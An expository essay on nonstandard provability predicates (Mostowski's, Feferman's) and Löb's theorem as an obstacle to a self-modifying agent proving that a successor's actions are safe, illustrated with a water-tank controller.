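# Nonstandard provability predicates and an agent's trust in its successors

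## What must an agent prove before it lets a successor act?

A provability predicate is a formula of arithmetic that holds of exactly the numbers that code theorems of a given formal theory. The ordinary one comes from Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness and expresses that a proof exists. Logicians have since built others that pick out the same theorems but obey different laws inside the theory. With some of these, the theory proves a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids for the ordinary predicate.

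These nonstandard predicates belong to pure logic, but they bear on a question about artificial agents. A program, the parent, might act only when it has a formal proof that the action serves its goal. One possible action is to write another program, the successor, and hand over control. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the parent must determine before handing over control whether it can rely on them.

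Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) formalised this question in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They call agents "tiling" if each approves the building of another much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this as a special kind of principal–agent problem, in which the initial agent decides exactly what the successor looks like but the successor may be far more intelligent. Even a future self is part of the environment, so the initial agent must establish facts about it as it would about any other object.

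### Proofs as numbers

The parent reasons in a theory T that is consistent, has a computable list of axioms, and contains Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. A proof in T is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. Every formula and every finite list of formulas has a code number, its Gödel number, so "p codes a proof of the formula with number x" is a relation between two numbers that a program can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the provability predicate the form "there is a p that codes a proof of x". Prov(φ) is the sentence that results when x is the number of φ.

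That T proves φ is a fact about T, whereas Prov(φ) is a sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not prove. If T proves φ, then T also proves Prov(φ), because the proof can be checked within T. The parent will want to go in the other direction inside T, from Prov(φ) to φ. Logicians call the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" reflection. In increasing strength, it can be asserted for one sentence, for each sentence of some class, or as a single statement about all the instances φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, which is called uniform reflection.

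### A water tank with three goals

In an invented example, a controller sends one of a few commands to the inlet of a water tank at every step. A known, computable law determines the next water level, always a whole number, from the current level and the command. The parent is the controller now in charge, and the successor is a program that would replace it. Nothing is random or hidden, which is unrealistic but leaves only the doubt about proofs.

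Suppose first that the level must stay below 100 for 1,000 steps. Anyone can check this by running the law 1,000 times. Sentences that a bounded computation decides are Δ0 sentences, and T proves the true ones and refutes the false ones by reproducing the computation.

A more ambitious goal is that the level never exceeds 100. The sentence expressing this goal is Π1 because it has the form "for every number n, P(n)", where P(n) can be checked for each n. One bad step would refute it, but no finite number of good steps can prove it, so a proof has to come from an argument about the law and the controller. Some true Π1 sentences have no proof in T.

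The third goal is that the controller eventually completes a valve test. This sentence is Σ1 because it has the form "some number has a checkable property", where the number is a step. A finite run can confirm it but never refute it. T proves every true Σ1 sentence because it can verify the number that makes the sentence true. Prov(φ) is also Σ1, where the number is the code of a proof of φ.

Before it acts, an agent has to prove an action sentence of the form "if the agent takes action b, goal G holds". In the tank, "the successor takes b at step t" is decidable, because one can run the successor's program and the law up to step t and check whether it takes b. A conditional whose first half is decidable falls in the class of its second half, so the action sentences for the three goals are Δ0, Π1 and Σ1, like the goals themselves.

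### Löb's theorem

Prov obeys three laws, which Martin Löb isolated in 1955 as a simpler replacement for conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, states them for any sentences φ and ψ:

- **D1** (necessitation): if T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ).
- **D2**: T proves Prov(φ → ψ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(ψ)).
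- **D3**: T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

D1 is a rule about what T proves. T itself proves that provable sentences are closed under modus ponens (D2) and that whatever is provable is provably provable (D3).

Löb's theorem then runs: if T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ. It answered a question of Leon Henkin's about sentences that assert their own provability, and the answer surprised people. All the theorems of PA are true of the natural numbers, yet PA proves the formal version of that fact, for a given sentence, only in the trivial case where it already proves the sentence. The proof is short, and it is worth seeing where each condition enters. Assume that T proves Prov(φ) → φ. By Gödel's technique of self-reference there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → φ). T then proves each of the following:

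1. L → (Prov(L) → φ), by the choice of L.
2. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → φ)), from 1 by D1.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ), from 2 by D2.
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)), from 3 by D2 again.
5. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)), by D3.
6. Prov(L) → Prov(φ), from 4 and 5.
7. Prov(L) → φ, from 6 and the assumption.
8. L, from 7 by the choice of L.
9. Prov(L), from 8 by D1.
10. φ, from 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. The statement that T is consistent is "0 = 1 is not provable". If T proved this statement, it would also prove Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because T proves any conditional whose first half it refutes. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T does not prove its own consistency when that consistency is expressed using Prov.

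Both theorems concern what can be derived within T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that the second theorem doesn't rule out other conclusive arguments for T's consistency, and for many theories such arguments exist. The designer of the tank's controller may have excellent reasons to think that T proves only truths, but a controller programmed to accept only proofs in T can't use them.

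### The parent's proof, line by line

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's set-up, the successor takes an action only if it has a proof of the action sentence. Their exact version is a little more lenient, since it also allows actions that lead to nothing of importance, and the parent must also show that an idle successor does no harm. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a design that would behave this way. A clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, proposes an action with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as a default. A simple verifier checks the proof, and if the check fails, the agent takes the default.

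Now let the parent work in T and let the successor use T as well. Fix a step t. Write takes(b) for "the successor takes action b at step t", start for "the parent starts the successor", and A(b) for the action sentence takes(b) → G. The parent's own rule demands a proof of its own action sentence, start → G. It would like to argue as follows, with every line a theorem of T:

1. start → (takes(b₁) or … or takes(bₖ)). Once started, the successor sends one of its k commands.
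2. takes(b) → Prov(A(b)), for each command b. The program sends b only after its checker has accepted a proof of A(b).
3. Prov(A(b)) → A(b), for each command b.
4. takes(b) → A(b), from 2 and 3.
5. takes(b) → G, from 4, because A(b) is itself the sentence takes(b) → G.
6. start → G, from 1 and 5.

Line 2 comes from reading the successor's program and requires no trust. Line 3 is reflection for the action sentence, and the parent cannot avoid it by using a different argument. Suppose the parent reached line 6 by some other route. The successor sends nothing unless it is started, so takes(b) → start is a theorem, and with line 6 it yields takes(b) → G, which is A(b). If T proves A(b), then T trivially proves Prov(A(b)) → A(b). So any proof of line 6, which is what licenses the successor, also gives T reflection for every command on the list.

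By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 only if it already proves A(b). The parent therefore needs a separate proof for each command that the goal holds if the successor sends it. One of the commands is "open the inlet fully and leave it open", which floods the tank. The parent would like to argue that the successor will never send this command because it would first have to prove a falsehood, but that argument relies on reflection again. The parent also cannot show in T that A(b) has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that even one sentence is unprovable would prove T consistent.

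Löb's theorem does not forbid the parent from doing the successor's work itself. With the 1,000-step goal, the parent could run the successor's program through all the steps, see which commands come out, and verify the level. The theorem is an obstacle to delegation, which was the point of building a successor. The parent will often be unable to simulate a program much more capable than itself, and it can never finish simulating a controller that runs forever. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces a paper on how agents can reason reliably about successors much more capable than themselves.

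A parent can check the proofs of an assistant that only proves theorems. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that learns that its assistant has proved a certain sentence. By Löb's theorem, the machine cannot act on this information alone, but it can fetch the proof and check it line by line, though this is tedious when the result is a foregone conclusion. A successor that acts is a harder case, because the parent has to decide before the proofs exist and without knowing what they will prove. Weaver says the parent has to affirm in advance the correctness of any such judgement that the successor might make.

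### Why not add reflection as an axiom?

If the parent lacks reflection, its designer could use the self-reference technique to build a theory T* whose axioms include reflection for T* itself, but T* would be inconsistent. In the tank example with the 1,000-step goal, let T* contain Prov(A(b)) → A(b) for every command b, where Prov now means provability in T*. By Löb's theorem, T* proves A(b) for every b, including "open the inlet fully". A successor that considers this command first and searches long enough finds the proof and floods the tank. The whole computation can be formalized in T*, so T* proves that the successor sent the command. T* then proves from A(b) that the level stayed below 100, and from the law that it did not.

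Fallenstein and Soares reach the same result in their own framework. They assume uniform reflection and show that the parent's argument then works with expected utility in place of a goal. But by Löb's theorem, the theory would then have to prove that every available action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst policy available.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe the procrastination paradox, which needs hardly any logic. In the tank example, the controller can run the valve test or wait at each step, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with its program unchanged. It reasons: "Suppose I wait. At the next step I will either run the test or have found a proof that the test gets done even if I wait again. Either way it gets done, so I may wait." The same reasoning applies at every step, so the test never happens. They report that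 a system by Christiano and others, which replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid Löb's theorem, had almost the same problem.

A controller that reasons in ordinary set theory (ZFC, the usual axioms) lacks reflection, so it cannot justify waiting and runs the test. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox, and they ask that any solution to the obstacle not reintroduce the paradox. A predicate that gave the parent reflection for all three tank goals without any drawback would therefore be suspect.

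A theory can safely include reflection for a weaker theory. Let T₀ = ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with uniform reflection for Tₙ. A parent that uses T₇ can license a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves line 3 when Prov means provability in T₆. That successor can license one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the chain reaches T₀, and the agent there cannot justify another successor this way. Each agent can also prove less than its parent, which is strange when the machines are supposed to be improving.

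Fallenstein and Soares report a better result for a restricted class of goals. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories (they prove only truths) in which each Tₙ proves uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁, restricted to sentences saying that something decidable holds at all times. The indices now go up, so the chain of successors need never stop. In a computable world, this class includes goals such as "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world", for every ℓ. It also includes the goal that the tank never overflows and, trivially, the goal that it stays below 100 for 1,000 steps, but not the valve test.

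### Three tests for a predicate

Lines 2 and 3 of the parent's argument suggest how to compare other predicates with Prov. If we replace Prov with another predicate P in both lines, so that the successor acts only when P holds of the action sentence, three questions arise. These questions were written for this comparison and are not an established standard in the literature.

- **Behaviour test.** Can the parent prove, from the successor's program, that P holds of the action sentence whenever the successor acts? This is line 2.
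- **Reflection test.** Can the parent prove that an action sentence is true when P holds of it? This is line 3, and the answer may depend on whether the sentence is Δ0, Π1 or Σ1.
- **Repetition test.** Can the successor license its own successor in the same way, and so on, without the chain running out or losing strength?

Ordinary provability in T easily passes the behaviour test. It fails the reflection test for every action sentence that the parent cannot prove by itself, so when parent and successor both use T, there is no chain to which the third test could apply. The descending theories pass the first two tests but fail the third. The ascending sequence passes all three for Δ0 and Π1 goals, so any new predicate should be compared with it.

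A predicate that makes one line easier to prove can make the other harder. Line 3 may be easier if P holds of very few sentences, or if P's definition lets T prove that P is well behaved. But the successor's checker verifies that a string is a correct proof in T, and the parent has to derive from this that P holds. If T cannot prove that step, the parent cannot conclude anything about what the successor does from the good behaviour of P.

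### Where the candidate predicates come from

Some of the proposals were designed for agents from the start, including the descending and ascending theories and Weaver's version of assertibility. Weaver adds to the theory a predicate for what one can assert with perfect rational justification, and lets an agent act on the assertibility of an action sentence as well as on the sentence itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) is a later proposal that starts from modal logics of knowledge and belief instead of arithmetic. It shows that several logics that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent through Löb's theorem once they admit reflective sentences, and it offers two replacements that avoid this.

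The predicates named after Solomon Feferman, J. Barkley Rosser and Andrzej Mostowski come from work on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, not on agents. Rosser was strengthening the first theorem. In Kurahashi's account, Feferman's and Mostowski's constructions mark the limits of the second, because each fails one of the conditions D2 and D3, and the proof of Löb's theorem above needs both. No one seems to have published an attempt to use such a predicate in a successor's action criterion, so what it would permit has to be worked out from the theorems.

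## Why is a proof of one's own consistency not enough?

Löb's theorem stops T from proving its own consistency, and it also stops the parent from proving that its successor's conclusions are true. A nonstandard provability predicate can remove the first obstacle without removing the second. Mostowski's predicate is the simplest one for which T proves a consistency statement. Even PA proves that statement, but the parent gains nothing from it.

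### Mostowski's predicate

Write Proof(φ, y) for "y codes a proof of φ in T". Mostowski's predicate, in the form that Kurahashi gives it, is:

M(φ): there is a y such that Proof(φ, y) and not Proof(0 ≠ 0, y).

M(φ) means that φ has a proof that is not a proof of 0 ≠ 0. Since T is consistent, it has no proof of 0 ≠ 0, so the second condition excludes nothing. M therefore holds of exactly the theorems of T, as Prov does. It is also Σ1, because a program can check both conditions on y.

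The consistency statement for M, ¬M(0 ≠ 0), means that no y both is and is not a proof of 0 ≠ 0. This is a truth of logic, so PA proves it without using any information about T. PA would also prove the corresponding sentence for an inconsistent theory, so the proof is no evidence that T is consistent.

Let φ be any sentence other than 0 ≠ 0. A proof is a list of formulas and proves only its last line, so a proof of φ cannot also be a proof of 0 ≠ 0. Every proof of φ therefore satisfies the extra clause. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves M(φ) ↔ Prov(φ) for every such φ.

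In the tank example, the action sentences A(b) are conditionals about commands and water levels, so none of them is the formula 0 ≠ 0. Löb's theorem therefore applies to M in full for these sentences, and M passes the behaviour test and fails the reflection test, just as Prov does. The parent has gained reflection only for 0 ≠ 0, which no successor will ever need.

T cannot prove ¬M(φ) even when φ is another plain falsehood, such as 0 = 1. This is a different formula from 0 ≠ 0, so ¬M(0 = 1) is equivalent to the ordinary statement of consistency, which T does not prove. Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, identifies the property that M lacks and calls it E: if T proves φ ↔ ψ, then T proves P(φ) ↔ P(ψ). If P has E and T proves ¬P(0 = 1), then T also proves ¬P(φ) for every sentence φ that it refutes, because it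 proves φ equivalent to 0 = 1. Without E, the proof may cover only one formula.

M also lacks D2. T proves M(0 = 0) and ¬M(0 ≠ 0). If T also proved the instance of D2 for these two sentences, it would prove that M does not hold of the conditional 0 = 0 → 0 ≠ 0. Any proof of 0 ≠ 0 would give a proof of this conditional, so T would also prove that 0 ≠ 0 has no proof, which is T's consistency in the ordinary sense.

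### Three ways to state consistency

For ordinary provability, "T is consistent" has several formulations, and PA proves the usual ones equivalent. For other predicates they can come apart. Kurahashi distinguishes three, where P is any provability predicate:

- **Löb's statement** is ¬P(0 ≠ 0): the sentence 0 ≠ 0 is not provable.
- **The schema** consists of the sentences P(φ) → ¬P(¬φ), one for each φ: φ and its negation are not both provable. T may need a different proof for each φ.
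- **Hilbert and Bernays's statement** covers all φ in one universal sentence: for every x, if P holds of x, then P does not hold of the negation of x.

Hilbert and Bernays's statement implies every instance of the schema. The schema implies Löb's statement, because necessitation gives P(0 = 0), and the instance for 0 = 0 then gives ¬P(0 ≠ 0). The converse implications fail in general. Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, adds the formulation that Gödel used, "some formula is not provable", which is weaker than all three. It is so weak that Löb's conditions D1, D2 and D3 are not enough to make it unprovable.

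T proves Löb's statement for Mostowski's predicate M, but it proves only the two trivial instances of the schema, where φ is 0 = 0 or 0 ≠ 0. For every other φ, M agrees with Prov on both φ and ¬φ, so "not both M(φ) and M(¬φ)" is equivalent to the ordinary consistency of T, which T cannot prove. Kogure and Kurahashi (2022), in *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics*, separate Löb's statement from the schema by a more general argument. M satisfies provable Σ1-completeness, meaning that T proves σ → M(σ) for every Σ1 sentence σ. By a theorem of Jeroslow and of Kreisel and Takeuti, for any Σ1 predicate with this property, there is an instance of the schema that T does not prove.

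One can also split consistency into one claim per possible proof instead of one per sentence. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) contrasts the single sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1" with the infinite family "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. T proves each member of the family by checking the number it mentions, but T does not prove the single sentence.

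T can likewise prove reflection for each number separately, but not always for all numbers at once. For each particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code such a proof, T proves φ. If it doesn't, T refutes the if-clause. A parent can therefore rely on any proof it has in front of it, but not on the bare claim that one exists.

### Consistent theories can prove falsehoods

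Each of these statements restricts which sentences are provable together. None of them connects provability with truth the way reflection does, by stating that if a sentence is provable, then it is true.

Suppose T is PA plus one extra axiom, "PA proves 0 = 1". The axiom is false, but T is consistent, because otherwise PA would refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. Suppose also that the tank's controller runs the valve test at step n if n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and otherwise waits. T proves that the controller will eventually run the test, but it never will, because there is no such proof. So T proves a false action sentence even though all three consistency statements for ordinary provability in T are true.

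The valve test is a Σ1 goal. Consistency is more useful for a Π1 goal, which helps to explain the appeal of consistency. Suppose T proves that the level never exceeds 100, but the level does exceed 100 at step n. The calculation of the level up to step n can be written as a proof in T that the level exceeds 100, so T is inconsistent. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore has no false Π1 theorems.

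For this to help the parent, T itself has to carry out the argument, with P in the place of provability. Let π be a Π1 sentence such as "the level never exceeds 100". T then needs two ingredients:

- If π is false, then P(¬π). This is an instance of provable Σ1-completeness, because ¬π is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence.
- P(π) and P(¬π) do not both hold. This is an instance of the schema.

Together they give P(π) → π. T can prove the Σ1-completeness of Prov and of M, but not the required instances of the schema. The theorem of Jeroslow and of Kreisel and Takeuti shows that no Σ1 predicate has both provable Σ1-completeness and a provable schema for all the relevant sentences. A proof of consistency for a Σ1 predicate therefore leads to Π1 reflection only if the predicate has a property that would have made the schema unprovable.

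Logicians often move from consistency to reflection, but under stated conditions. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) requires a "normal" provability predicate, meaning one for which elementary arithmetic (a weak fragment of PA) proves the laws of the modal logic K. In arithmetical terms, these laws amount to necessitation and D2. Mostowski's predicate is not normal because it lacks D2.

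### A limit that needs only necessitation

One could still hope for a predicate that gives reflection by some other route, without any detour through consistency. For reflection in full this is impossible, and the proof is shorter than that of Löb's theorem. Let P be any formula for which T has necessitation: whenever T proves φ, it proves P(φ). By Gödel's technique of self-reference there is a sentence δ such that T proves δ ↔ ¬P(δ). Suppose that T also proves reflection for δ. T then proves each of the following:

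1. δ → ¬P(δ), by the choice of δ.
2. P(δ) → δ, by the assumption.
3. P(δ) → ¬P(δ), from 2 and 1.
4. ¬P(δ), from 3.
5. δ, from 4 by the choice of δ.
6. P(δ), from 5 by necessitation.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so if T is consistent, it does not prove P(δ) → δ. The proof uses neither D2 nor D3, and it works however P was constructed and whether or not P holds of anything besides theorems. When P holds of exactly the theorems of T, P(δ) is false because δ is not a theorem, so the sentence P(δ) → δ is true even though T cannot prove it.

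The result goes back to Richard Montague in 1963. Halbach (2025), in *Diagonalization and the Paradoxes*, states it in the form needed here, that the schema "if □φ, then φ" is inconsistent with necessitation, where □ is a predicate of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) presents it as a formal version of the paradox of the knower, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not known by anyone." Instead of a rule of necessitation, that version assumes that the theorems of arithmetic are knowable, that reflection is itself knowable, and that knowability is closed under logical consequence. The proof needs these assumptions only to reach line 6.

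Modal systems such as KT and S4 combine reflection and necessitation without contradiction because their □ is an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, and their language cannot construct δ. A provability predicate applies to the code numbers of sentences, and a language that can describe its own sentences in this way can also construct δ.

The limit applies to every provability predicate, because they all have necessitation. *The provability logic of all provability predicates* (Kurahashi, 2023) proves that they have nothing else in common. The provability logic of a predicate P consists of the modal formulas that T proves under every translation, where a translation replaces □ with P and each propositional letter with a sentence of arithmetic. Robert Solovay showed that if T proves no false Σ1 sentences, the provability logic of Prov is GL, which includes Löb's theorem as an axiom.

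The principles common to all provability predicates form a far weaker logic, N, the "pure logic of necessitation". Its only axioms are the tautologies, and its only rules are modus ponens and necessitation. Kurahashi also constructs a single Σ1 predicate whose logic is exactly N. T does not prove D2, D3 or any of the three consistency statements for this predicate, although it defines the same set of theorems as Prov.

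The fact that P holds of exactly the theorems of T is therefore of very little use to the parent. Apart from necessitation, anything useful that T can prove about P must come from P's particular definition.

### What the limit leaves open

By Löb's theorem, the parent cannot have reflection for any sentence that T does not already prove. The limit from necessitation guarantees only that reflection fails for one sentence, δ. How much that failure matters depends on what kind of sentence δ is.

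If P is Σ1, then ¬P(δ) is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so one can choose δ to be Π1. T therefore cannot prove reflection for all Π1 sentences, a class that includes the goal of never overflowing. If P has a more complex definition, δ is more complex as well, so the limit does not rule out reflection for all Π1 sentences.

For a Σ1 predicate P, T may also prove reflection for smaller classes of sentences. T proves reflection for any true Δ0 sentence because it proves the sentence itself. For a false one, T needs to prove that P does not hold of the sentence. With Mostowski's predicate, T can prove this only for 0 ≠ 0, but with a predicate that has property E and a provable version of Löb's statement, T can prove it for every false Δ0 sentence. In that case a consistency statement does justify some trust in a successor, though the parent could have checked any single Δ0 sentence by computing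 its truth value itself.

The parent's argument needs reflection only for k action sentences, not for all sentences of their class, so it is also fair to object that no parent will meet a sentence as artificial as δ. However, one can wire a tank to produce the same problem. Let G be "the level never exceeds 100", let P be Σ1, and make the tank overflow at step n exactly when n is a witness for P(G). By self-reference, the wiring can be defined in terms of G even though G is about the wiring. T then proves G ↔ ¬P(G), so G has the property that defined δ, and T cannot prove reflection for G.

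Ordinary tanks are not like this, and a suitable P might give reflection for all k action sentences about an ordinary tank. But a parent that hands over control without knowing which tank or goal its successor will face needs reflection for the whole class.

Adding further layers of provability does not help either. A parent might ask only for the principle "if P(P(φ)), then φ", perhaps because its successor will have proved only that a further successor's conclusion is provable. If δ is now chosen to be equivalent to ¬P(P(δ)), the same steps lead to a contradiction after two uses of necessitation. The argument works for any number of layers. Accordingly, Kogure (2024), in *Arithmetical completeness for some extensions of the pure logic of necessitation*, finds that no logic that adds such a principle to N is the provability logic of any predicate.

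### Giving up necessitation

Necessitation is the only assumption about P in the proof, so one could keep reflection and give up necessitation instead. T proves every true Σ1 sentence, so if P is Σ1 and P(φ) is true for every theorem φ of T, necessitation follows. A Σ1 predicate without necessitation must therefore fail to hold of some theorem of T. If P is more complex, P(φ) can be true for every theorem φ even though T cannot prove P(φ) for some of them.

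The difficulty arises in the behaviour test, where the parent must get from Prov(A(b)) to P(A(b)). The parent does not know which action sentences have proofs, so it wants one argument that covers them all. Such an argument would restore necessitation for action sentences, because whenever T proves A(b) it also proves Prov(A(b)), and the argument would then yield P(A(b)). Where necessitation fails, the successor can have a correct proof of a sentence while the parent still cannot show that P holds of that sentence.

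A milder option is to restrict necessitation. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander 2012) reviews several attempts. In 1960, John Myhill proposed applying the rule only to purely arithmetical sentences, and Halbach later restricted it to sentences that do not contain a particular predicate. If P is a new symbol added to the language of arithmetic, either restriction blocks line 6, because δ contains P, but still allows the rule for sentences about water levels.

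This still does not give the parent both lines of its argument. Necessitation is a rule about what T proves, whereas line 2 requires the implication Prov(A(b)) → P(A(b)) to be a theorem of T. If T proved both this implication and P(A(b)) → A(b), it would prove Prov(A(b)) → A(b), and Löb's theorem would apply again.

Alexander restricts necessitation according to how a sentence is derived instead of its form. His systems have global axioms, which the agent fully trusts, and local axioms, which are true but which the agent may not know. Necessitation applies only to sentences that can be derived without local axioms. Alexander proves that PA, D2 and D3 as global axioms are then consistent with reflection as a local axiom. One can still derive δ and ¬P(δ), as in lines 4 and 5, but the derivation uses reflection, so necessitation can no longer be applied to δ to get P(δ).

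He also gives a case that Myhill's restriction cannot handle. Let Ψ be a true arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove, and suppose we want to describe someone who knows only what PA proves. We assert Ψ and that this person does not know it. Since Ψ is arithmetical, Myhill's rule lets us infer that the person knows Ψ, a contradiction. Making Ψ a local axiom blocks the inference. A parent is in the same position when it has learned an arithmetical fact that its successor's theory cannot prove.

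Alexander does not discuss successor agents, but his consistency proof shows how much trust in successors the system would allow. He interprets P as "follows from the global part of the system", so a parent that uses reflection as a local axiom reasons in a stronger theory than the one whose theorems it trusts. It can license a successor that uses only the global axioms. That successor has no reflection for its own theory, so it cannot license another successor with the same theory. This is again a descending sequence of theories, but with only one step.

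## What does a Feferman-style predicate let an agent prove about its successor?

Mostowski's predicate makes its consistency statement provable by excluding one formula, while Solomon Feferman's predicate excludes axioms. With Feferman's predicate, the parent can prove reflection for every Π1 goal, including the goal that the tank never overflows, which it could not do with ordinary provability or Mostowski's predicate. The parent still cannot use this reflection to license a successor, because the problem is now in the second line of its argument instead of the third.

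### Counting only the axioms that are consistent so far

PA has infinitely many axioms, since induction takes a separate axiom for each formula. Order them by code number, and let PAₙ be the finite set of those with code at most n. Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, counts an axiom only if it is jointly consistent with all the axioms before it. The resulting predicate is:

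F(φ): there is an n such that PAₙ proves φ and PAₙ is consistent.

PA is consistent, so every axiom counts, and F holds of exactly the theorems of PA. If PA were inconsistent, only the axioms before the first one that is inconsistent with those preceding it would count, and F would mean provability from those axioms.

Feferman built this as a cautionary example. In *My route to arithmetization*, he recalls wanting to know which formal sentences can properly stand for "T is consistent", given that many non-equivalent formulas define the same set of axioms. One option was to accept any formula for which PA can prove, for each number, whether it is an axiom. The definition behind F meets this standard, yet PA proves the resulting consistency statement, so the standard is too lax. Feferman also proved that the second incompleteness theorem holds whenever the formula defining the axioms is Σ1.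 F escapes the theorem because "PAₙ is consistent" is Π1.

### Which laws F obeys

PA refutes F(0 ≠ 0) by logic alone, since a consistent set of axioms does not prove 0 ≠ 0. It can do the same for Mostowski's predicate, but for F it can also prove that F(φ) and F(¬φ) never both hold. Suppose they did, because PAₘ proves φ and PAₙ proves ¬φ, where both sets are consistent. The larger set contains the smaller, so it would prove both φ and ¬φ, which a consistent set cannot do. PA can carry out this argument for all φ at once, so it proves Hilbert and Bernays's consistency statement for F, the strongest of the three.

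*Second incompleteness theorem* (Pianigiani, 2025) proves in two cases that the axioms that count under a Feferman-style predicate are consistent. If PA is consistent, so are these axioms, because they all belong to PA. If PA is inconsistent, they are still consistent, because they all come before the point where the contradiction first appears. As with Mostowski's predicate, the proof is therefore no evidence that PA is consistent.

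D2 holds for the same reason as the consistency statement. If PAₘ proves φ → ψ, PAₙ proves φ, and both are consistent, then the larger of the two proves ψ.

Necessitation (D1) relies on a theorem Mostowski proved in 1952, that PA proves the consistency of PAₙ for each particular n. Logicians call a theory with this property reflexive. Suppose PA proves φ using axioms with codes up to n. PA can prove that this proof is valid, but to derive F(φ) it must also prove that PAₙ is consistent, and Mostowski's theorem shows that it can. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because PA does not prove the single statement "for every n, PAₙ is consistent", which is equivalent to PA's own consistency.

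Feferman's construction works for any reflexive theory that contains PA, including every extension of PA in the same language. Some extensions in richer languages have only finitely many axioms. In these theories, the axioms up to some n include all of them, so the theory would have to prove its own consistency to get necessitation. From here on, both controllers use PA.

D3 must fail because PA proves ¬F(0 ≠ 0), which would be unprovable if D1, D2 and D3 all held. Kurahashi and Pianigiani both trace the failure to the fact that F is not Σ1. The usual proof of D3 relies on PA proving that true Σ1 sentences are provable, so it does not apply to F(φ), which also asserts that a set of axioms is consistent. *Peano's Smart Children* (Visser 1989) shows that F(φ) is Δ2, which means that PA proves it equivalent both to a sentence of the form "for some x, for every y" and to one of the form "for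 every x, for some y", where a bounded computation checks what follows.

### Reflection for the tank that never overflows

Π1 reflection follows from Σ1-completeness and the consistency schema. PA cannot prove both of these for any Σ1 predicate, but it proves both for F, which is not Σ1.

The schema follows from the consistency statement above. Visser's proof of Σ1-completeness uses Robinson arithmetic, a theory with finitely many axioms and no induction. Robinson arithmetic proves every true Σ1 sentence, and PA can prove that it does. For a large enough q, PA_q proves all the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, and so proves every true Σ1 sentence σ. By reflexivity, PA also proves that PA_q is consistent. PA therefore proves σ → F(σ).

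Let G be "the level never exceeds 100". If G is false, then F(¬G) holds, because ¬G is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence. The consistency statement then rules out F(G), so PA proves F(G) → G.

Pianigiani gives the same argument for ordinary provability, where one has to assume that the theory is consistent, which is equivalent to assuming Π1 reflection. With F, PA proves the consistency statement, so it also proves Π1 reflection. Visser notes this for a close variant of F.

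The argument also works uniformly, so PA proves a single statement covering all Π1 sentences, whichever tank the successor will control. The limit from necessitation still applies, but the sentence δ for which reflection fails is now Δ2 and lies outside the Π1 class.

F thus passes the reflection test for Δ0 and Π1 goals. Even for the command "open the inlet fully and leave it open", the parent can prove that if F holds of the action sentence, which states that the command keeps the level at or below 100, then the command does keep it there.

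### Löb's theorem returns in the second line

The parent can prove takes(b) → Prov(A(b)) from the successor's program. But to use the reflection it has just gained, it needs takes(b) → F(A(b)). The missing step is Prov(A(b)) → F(A(b)).

Neither Feferman nor Visser discusses successor agents, and the following argument, which applies their theorems to the tank, does not seem to have a published source. Suppose that A(b) is Π1 and that PA proves the missing step. PA then proves:

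1. Prov(A(b)) → F(A(b)), by the assumption.
2. F(A(b)) → A(b), by Π1 reflection for F.
3. Prov(A(b)) → A(b), from 1 and 2.
4. A(b), from 3 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves the missing step only for action sentences that it already proves, and for those the step is trivial because necessitation gives F(A(b)) directly. For every other Π1 action sentence, the parent cannot infer F(A(b)) from the successor's proof, and F fails the behaviour test.

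Prov and F hold of the same sentences, but PA does not prove that they do. In Visser's analysis, PA proves that if PA is consistent, then Prov(φ) and F(φ) are equivalent for every φ, but it does not prove that PA is consistent. The general statement "whatever is provable is Feferman-provable" is equivalent in PA to the consistency of PA. It implies consistency because PA proves that 0 ≠ 0 is not Feferman-provable, so under the general statement 0 ≠ 0 is not provable either.

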